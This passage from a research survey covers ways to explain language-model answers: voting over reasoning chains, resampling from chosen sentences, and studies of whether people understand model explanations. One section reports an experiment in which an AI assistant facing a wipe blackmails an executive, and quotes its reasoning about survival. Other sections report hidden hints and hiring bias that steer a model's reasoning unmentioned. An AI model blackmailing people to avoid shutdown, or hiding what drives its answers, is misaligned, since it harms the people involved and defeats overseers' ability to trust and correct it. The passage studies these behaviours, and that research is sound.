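Each of the m chains is a component with a weight of 1/m, and it gives its own answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. Equal weights are correct because the model already writes probable chains more often. Wang and colleagues used 40 chains with PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, and voting raised accuracy on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each chain by its raw probability as well gave only 59.9%. This counts a chain's probability twice, and it favours short chains because every additional token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Weights adjusted for length were nearly equal, so accuracy was 74.1%, close to the result with equal weights.

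Suppose 40 chains about the bat in the garage produce 24 votes for "no" and 16 for "yes". The 60% vote share estimates how often this model, at this sampling setting, answers "no", with a standard error of about 8 points. This is useful because a reader who saw only one of the 16 chains for "yes" might have thought the matter was settled.

The share does not show why "no" won. Perhaps "bat" means a baseball bat in 15 of the 24 chains and an animal that will sleep until dark in the other nine, but all 24 count the same in the vote. A reader could sort the chains by meaning and so recover the latent variable from the original example, but only if each chain makes the meaning clear. The sorted chains would then also show how the model interprets the question when nobody supplies the two meanings.

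A vote has an advantage over a substitution mixture because its chains are what the model writes anyway when asked the question, so the vote share can differ from the model's usual behaviour only by sampling error. The gap that Potash measured between a direct answer and a weighted average can't arise. But voting needs answers that a program can match and count, so it doesn't work directly for essays or advice.

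Chains can also agree because the same error influenced them. For example, if the question includes a professor's wrong opinion, that opinion may sway most of the chains and make the vote look more decisive.

Reading several chains helps expose some of these influences. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance was nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 chains. A rate of 13% per chain would be enough to produce this, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Someone who read a single chain could therefore easily miss the hint. The chance stayed below 0.5 for the two other models. More chains made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

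### Resampling from a chosen sentence

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to explain a reasoning model's decision, because the model could have written many others and the effect of a sentence depends on what would have happened without it. They go back to a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there many times.

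Their main case is a well-known test scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails. Alex learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that the same executive is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and measured the effect of each sentence in four steps:

1. They cut the chain off just before the sentence.
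2. The model continued from the cut 100 times.
3. A program kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning.
4. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and the researchers compared them with the outcomes when the original sentence was in place.

The measure of effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

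importance = Σ_a p(a | sentence absent) × log [ p(a | sentence absent) / p(a | sentence present) ]

The model often restates a deleted idea a few sentences later, which hides the effect of deleting it. The researchers therefore made a stricter version of the measure that uses only continuations in which nothing similar reappears. They also measured an idea's resilience, the number of rounds of resampling it took to get rid of it.

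All types of sentence seemed about equally important on the simple measure, but on the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to threaten the executive by email, mattered most. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were each 50% likely, an importance of 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about four percentage points.

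A reader of one of these chains would probably have concluded that the model resorted to blackmail to survive. The resampling shows that the sentence about survival made little difference, but survival may still have mattered, because the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt throughout and a model could act on the threat without writing the sentence. Macar and colleagues also caution that their measures do not reveal what happens inside the model.

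The experiments also cast doubt on tests that edit a chain by hand. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or moral concern, or sentences from other chains, hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled until the model itself produced such a sentence at the same point, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. The reasoning continued as if the sentence were not there after 24.5% of the handwritten insertions and 11.4% of the resampled ones. Earlier experiments that inserted mistakes into a chain, including those of Lanham and colleagues, may therefore have underestimated how much models depend on their reasoning.

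#### How an unmentioned hint affects the text

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues looked for the effect of a hint in reasoning that never mentions it. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and 40 exam questions for which a hint made the model give the hinted wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

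Transplanting more of the chain made the model give the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence where the reasoning went wrong. In the full set of chains, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint. The hint seems to affect many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. Each sentence can look reasonable even though together they lead to the hinted answer, so a reader has no obvious place to look for the leakage.

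The last case concerns job applications. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, based on résumés that were identical except for the name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. The researchers chose eight résumés with mixed decisions, sampled 500 chains for each name, and sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the chance of an interview when the model writes one of its sentences:

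effect(C) = average of [ p(yes | chain including the sentence) − p(yes | chain before it) ]

Sentences that called the candidate overqualified counted strongly against an interview. The kinds of sentence that appeared more often for Black women than for white men tended to have more positive effects, though the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the effect of race and gender on the decision. This figure may be too high, because this kind of regression can't separate sentences that shaped the decision from sentences that only stated it.

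Much like a probabilistic layer, this analysis is an explicit calculation on the results of many model calls, using clusters and average effects. But it explains the model's own decisions instead of producing a new one.

#### Whether a reader could spot the important sentences

Resampling would be unnecessary if careful readers could tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could do so. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the probability of the model's final answer, which they estimated from 50 continuations before the step and 50 after it. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice stopped to consider whether it had made an error. The probability did not change the first time, but it rose from about 52% to 94% the second time because the model had found a wrong sign.

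Only 1.8% of steps in the main test changed the probability by more than 10 points. Language models without special training were poor at finding these steps from the text. After training, they did well on solutions with a wrong final answer, where 55% to 60% of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest were important. For correct solutions, the figure was only 8% to 16%. People might do better than these models, but the two remarks in the geometry problem give a reader little sign of whether they are important.

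A step can score zero even if the answer depends on it, because writing down a calculation that the model would nearly always carry out makes the answer no more likely.

Du and colleagues also added a hint to 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. The hint reduced the share of responses containing at least one important step from 58% to 15%. This is compatible with the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found in *Thought Branches*, because the two experiments handled the hint differently. Du and colleagues left it in the prompt, where it could affect every continuation from the start. Macar and colleagues removed it, so they measured only the influence that had already passed into the text.

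### Layers and chains side by side

The components of the binne bam mixture differ only in two words, so a reader can compare any two of them and attribute the difference to those words. Two chains of thought can differ in every sentence, so they become comparable only when someone sorts them into categories, as *Thought Branches* does with types of sentence. Someone therefore still has to choose the variables for free text, but only when they want to analyse it.

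| Account | Who chooses the components | What a reader can compare | Calls in the examples | Which answer it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution mixture | A designer and a model | Variants that differ in known words | 100 scores | The pipeline's |
| One chain of thought | The model | Nothing | 1 | The model's, if the chain is faithful |
| Vote over chains | The model, by sampling | Final answers | 40 | The vote's, and how often the model gives it |
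| Resampling | The model writes, a researcher sorts | Outcomes with and without an idea | 100 per sentence | The model's |

At 100 continuations per sentence, resampling a chain of 50 sentences takes 5,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation, and Boppana and colleagues consider it too much for thorough resampling of very large models or very long chains. Unlike voting, which works with any model, resampling also requires the raw reasoning and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it, so people who see only a summary can't use it.

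Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the reader wants to do. A layer is better for checking that the answer follows from the recorded steps, because no formula connects a chain of thought to its answer. A layer may also be easier to correct. Experts' edits to IDEA's factors fixed more errors than the same feedback given in words, although the test used only cases that IDEA had got wrong. But a chain of thought is more likely to include a consideration that no designer listed, and it is closer to the direct answer because the model wrote both in the same run. ThinkSum was more accurate than chain of thought in 2022, but that result doesn't affect these comparisons.

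A layer does not solve the problem of hints either. If the question includes a professor's opinion, that opinion appears in all 25 variants and may push them all towards the same answer. No variant then stands out, so the record doesn't show the cause, just as home advantage cancelled out in PRISM. If the layer uses a reasoning model, each call may also have a chain of thought with its own omissions.

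People can find such causes by changing the question and comparing the answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this with an AI agent that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a random-number function with inputs named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30, which showed that the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

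Each investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one to two dollars. It doesn't require the model's reasoning or its token probabilities. When Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

One possible substitution is to rename the inputs, such as by replacing "binne" with "rabbit". ThinkSum averages over its variants of the question to get a new answer, but a reader who wants to explain the model's direct answer has to compare the variants with the original question.

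## Whether people understand answers better with the structure shown

The fifth premise is that people can use the account. Researchers test this by having people predict a system's output for a new case, look for its mistakes, or decide when to accept its answers. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. For example, they may know exactly what a pricing formula will output and still not notice that the price is absurd. Asking people whether an explanation seems clear doesn't measure any of these abilities.

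There seems to be no published experiment in which people saw a mixture over substitutions. IDEA's small study, in which experts edited factors, is the only test described so far where people used a probabilistic layer over a language model. The other evidence comes from simpler statistical models and from language-model answers shown with other kinds of structure.

### A formula in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most careful experiments, four studies with 3,800 people in total that used a formula for pricing New York apartments. Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone outside a comparison group also saw the same predicted price. The formula was a weighted sum of either all eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people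 saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The first experiment assigned 1,250 people to one of these four versions or to the comparison group, which saw no predictions.

People who saw the two-fact formula with its weights were the best at predicting its output. The effect was large, roughly 0.9 standard deviations when converted from the reported test statistics. But they followed the formula's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the formula was more accurate on ordinary apartments than they were.

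Seeing the weights made it harder for people to correct a serious mistake. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high. People who saw the weights stayed closer to that price than people who did not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.3 when 750 other people did the same task with prices typical of the whole country.

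Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula, and seeing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The two groups did not differ significantly when the message was shown, but the harm reappeared without it. People who saw all eight weights also did worst at predicting the output, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

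The weights were still useful for finding faults. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the formula would overprice bathrooms. A developer checking a layer is much like the researchers, while a customer who reads one answer is more like the participants.

These results apply only partly to layers over language models. The version of IDEA without interactions is also a short sum with fixed weights, so people could probably learn to predict it once they know the factor values. A mixture is harder to predict because its probabilities change with each question, whereas the weight on a bathroom is the same for every apartment. Knowing what the model returned after "rabbit hut" may not help with "parrot cage".

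The distraction seems more likely to transfer, since the published binne bam example has 100 probabilities and the full housing formula has eight weights. More numbers do not worsen performance on every task, though. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports that the number of features had no detectable effect on how well people picked the more accurate of two models.

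### Reading networks and conditional probabilities

Bayesian networks are closer to a probabilistic layer in form. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with conditional probabilities that specify how each variable depends on the ones pointing to it. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), 20 people, most with little or no knowledge of such networks, saw explanations of one in several formats. The table did worst, with 11 people voting it the most confusing format and 13 unable to draw any conclusion from it. A written scenario left people with the fewest doubts about their conclusions, though that doesn't show the conclusions were right. The sample is small, but the table's poor result is a reason for caution about showing mixtures as tables, which is the obvious way to print them.

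Turning the probabilities into sentences does not always help. In the same survey, eight people found a format made of generated sentences the most confusing. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) describes an evaluation of verbal explanations in which participants took a median of 25 minutes and some did not understand the task.

The best format may depend on the question. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people either direct explanations of causal graphs or stories about the same graphs. The format made the clearest difference on questions about which other variables to adjust for when estimating a total effect.

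A responsibility is a conditional probability, which people often misread. In the garage example, the animal reading of "bat" had a probability of 0.86 given the answer "yes". In counts, 40 out of 100 such messages are about animals, and 36 of those get a "yes". The other 60 are about wooden bats, and 6 of those get a "yes". So 36 of the 42 "yes" answers come from the animal reading. Psychologists have generally found that people solve problems of this kind more often when they see counts instead of percentages. A layer could easily print its record as counts, but nobody has tested whether this would help people understand a mixture.

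### Predicting a language model from its explanations

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could predict a language model's answers from its explanations. Participants read the model's answer to one question, along with its explanation, and then inferred its answer to a related question. For example, if a model's output states that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

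On yes-or-no questions, inferences drawn from the models' explanations matched the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 80% of the time. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Explanations that people rated as more sensible were no better for predicting the models' answers (correlation about 0.02), although raters agreed with each other fairly well on these ratings (0.38).

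The 80% figure excludes questions for which the explanation implied no answer, and no group predicted without an explanation, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first from the model's original answer alone and then with its explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

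The two-point gain is too small to firmly support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people predict the model, since there were only about 100 questions of each of seven types. People's confidence grew much more than their understanding, if their understanding grew at all. A mixture would therefore need to help people predict the model only slightly to do better than written reasoning, at least with GPT-4, which is now old.

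### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Explanations also make people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with prepared answers from a language model. When the answers had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

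People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (70%) than when they were consistent (83%). One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and they arose by chance, so differences between the questions could account for part of the gap. Still, the result gives some support for showing intermediate steps that a reader can compare with each other.

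More structure does not always make errors easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people answers from GPT-5 in six formats. These included a bare answer, an ordinary chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, a list of subproblems, and the majority chain from self-consistency with its agreement score. To test error detection, they planted one mistake in each of 42 reasoning texts.

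Participants preferred the plans and subproblems, but were better at detecting and locating errors in the plain chain of thought. They also reported errors in correct reasoning more often when it was shown in the formats they preferred. This is the closest experiment to the one needed to test a mixture, but none of the six formats let a reader calculate the answer from recorded probabilities, and participants didn't have to predict the model's answers to new questions.

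### Showing several answers, or probabilities for the parts

A mixture shows readers that different versions of a question can lead to different answers. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested something similar. They gave 252 people one, two or three passages written by a language model about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany.

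Disagreement between the passages lowered people's opinion of the AI. It also improved scores on questions about the content by only about 0.1 standard deviations among people who read two passages, and had no significant effect on scores among those who read three.

The passages influenced people's answers more strongly. Of the people who first guessed the United Kingdom, 18 of 19 switched to Germany when every passage they saw named Germany. When one of three passages named the United Kingdom, 11 of 16 still switched. Seeing that passage may have helped a few people stay with the United Kingdom, which was the correct answer.

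Agreement among a model's samples can be a poor guide to accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 sampled answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found that agreement was only a weak to moderate predictor of whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The most consistent model's samples often agreed strongly on the science questions, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Some participants in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), who saw ten responses to one prompt, treated agreement as a sign of accuracy. A reader who sees that 23 of 25 variants favour "animals" could easily make the same mistake.

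*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested attaching probabilities to the parts of an answer. In the study, 192 people judged answers to difficult medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw each answer as a graph that connected a central claim to arguments for and against it, and showed the model's uncertainty score for the claim and each argument. Of everything tested so far, this graph looks most like a probabilistic layer's record.

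People with the graph were right 65% of the time, compared with 66% for people with no uncertainty scores. The graph also led people to search the web on fewer questions, an estimated 25% instead of 34%, and to click on fewer of the links in the answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the graph may have let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. That would be a benefit if it had made their judgments more accurate, but it did not.

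The result may reflect the scores more than the graph. GPT-4o mini stated its own uncertainty to produce the scores, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good scores, because models are often overconfident in practice. A probabilistic layer might do better with more accurate probabilities, but it could have the same problem if it relies on those a model states.

### The experiment that is missing

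A direct test of the fifth premise would use one model and one set of questions, and randomly assign people to see a bare answer, an answer with written reasoning, or an answer with its mixture. The questions should be too hard for people to answer from what they already know. The binne bam question would be too easy, since nearly everyone can see that the answer is "animals".

The answers would have to be the same in all three groups. Otherwise one group might do better only because its answers were easier to judge. The researchers would choose questions on which all three methods give the same answer, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This leaves out cases where the layer changes the answer, so those would need a separate set of questions.

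A fourth group could see the mixture with its rows of probabilities shuffled, so that the numbers for "rabbit hut" might appear beside "cat cottage". With equal weights, shuffling whole rows leaves the average, and therefore the answer, unchanged. The table would look just as convincing, but its probabilities would be beside the wrong words. If this group did as well as the one with the real table, any benefit would not come from the table's content.

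In the prediction test, all participants would see altered questions, such as one where a "bam" is redefined as a luxury dwelling. Asking what happens without "rabbit" would be unfair, because only people shown the mixture have seen that word. Participants would predict both the direct answer and the pipeline answer, since the record might help them predict only the pipeline answer.

For error detection, the score would be the share of wrong answers people reject minus the share of right answers they reject. Someone who rejects 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones scores 40 points, and someone who rejects everything scores zero.

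Language models can't replace human participants. When Hong and Roth used models as judges, explanations improved the models' predictions by about 15 to 31 points on average, compared with two points for people. They also compared one judge's predictions with people's, and the two matched only about 60% of the time.

The experiment would not have to be very large. If each person makes ten predictions, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. But detecting a two-point gain, like the one in Hong and Roth's study, would take about 2,600 people per group.
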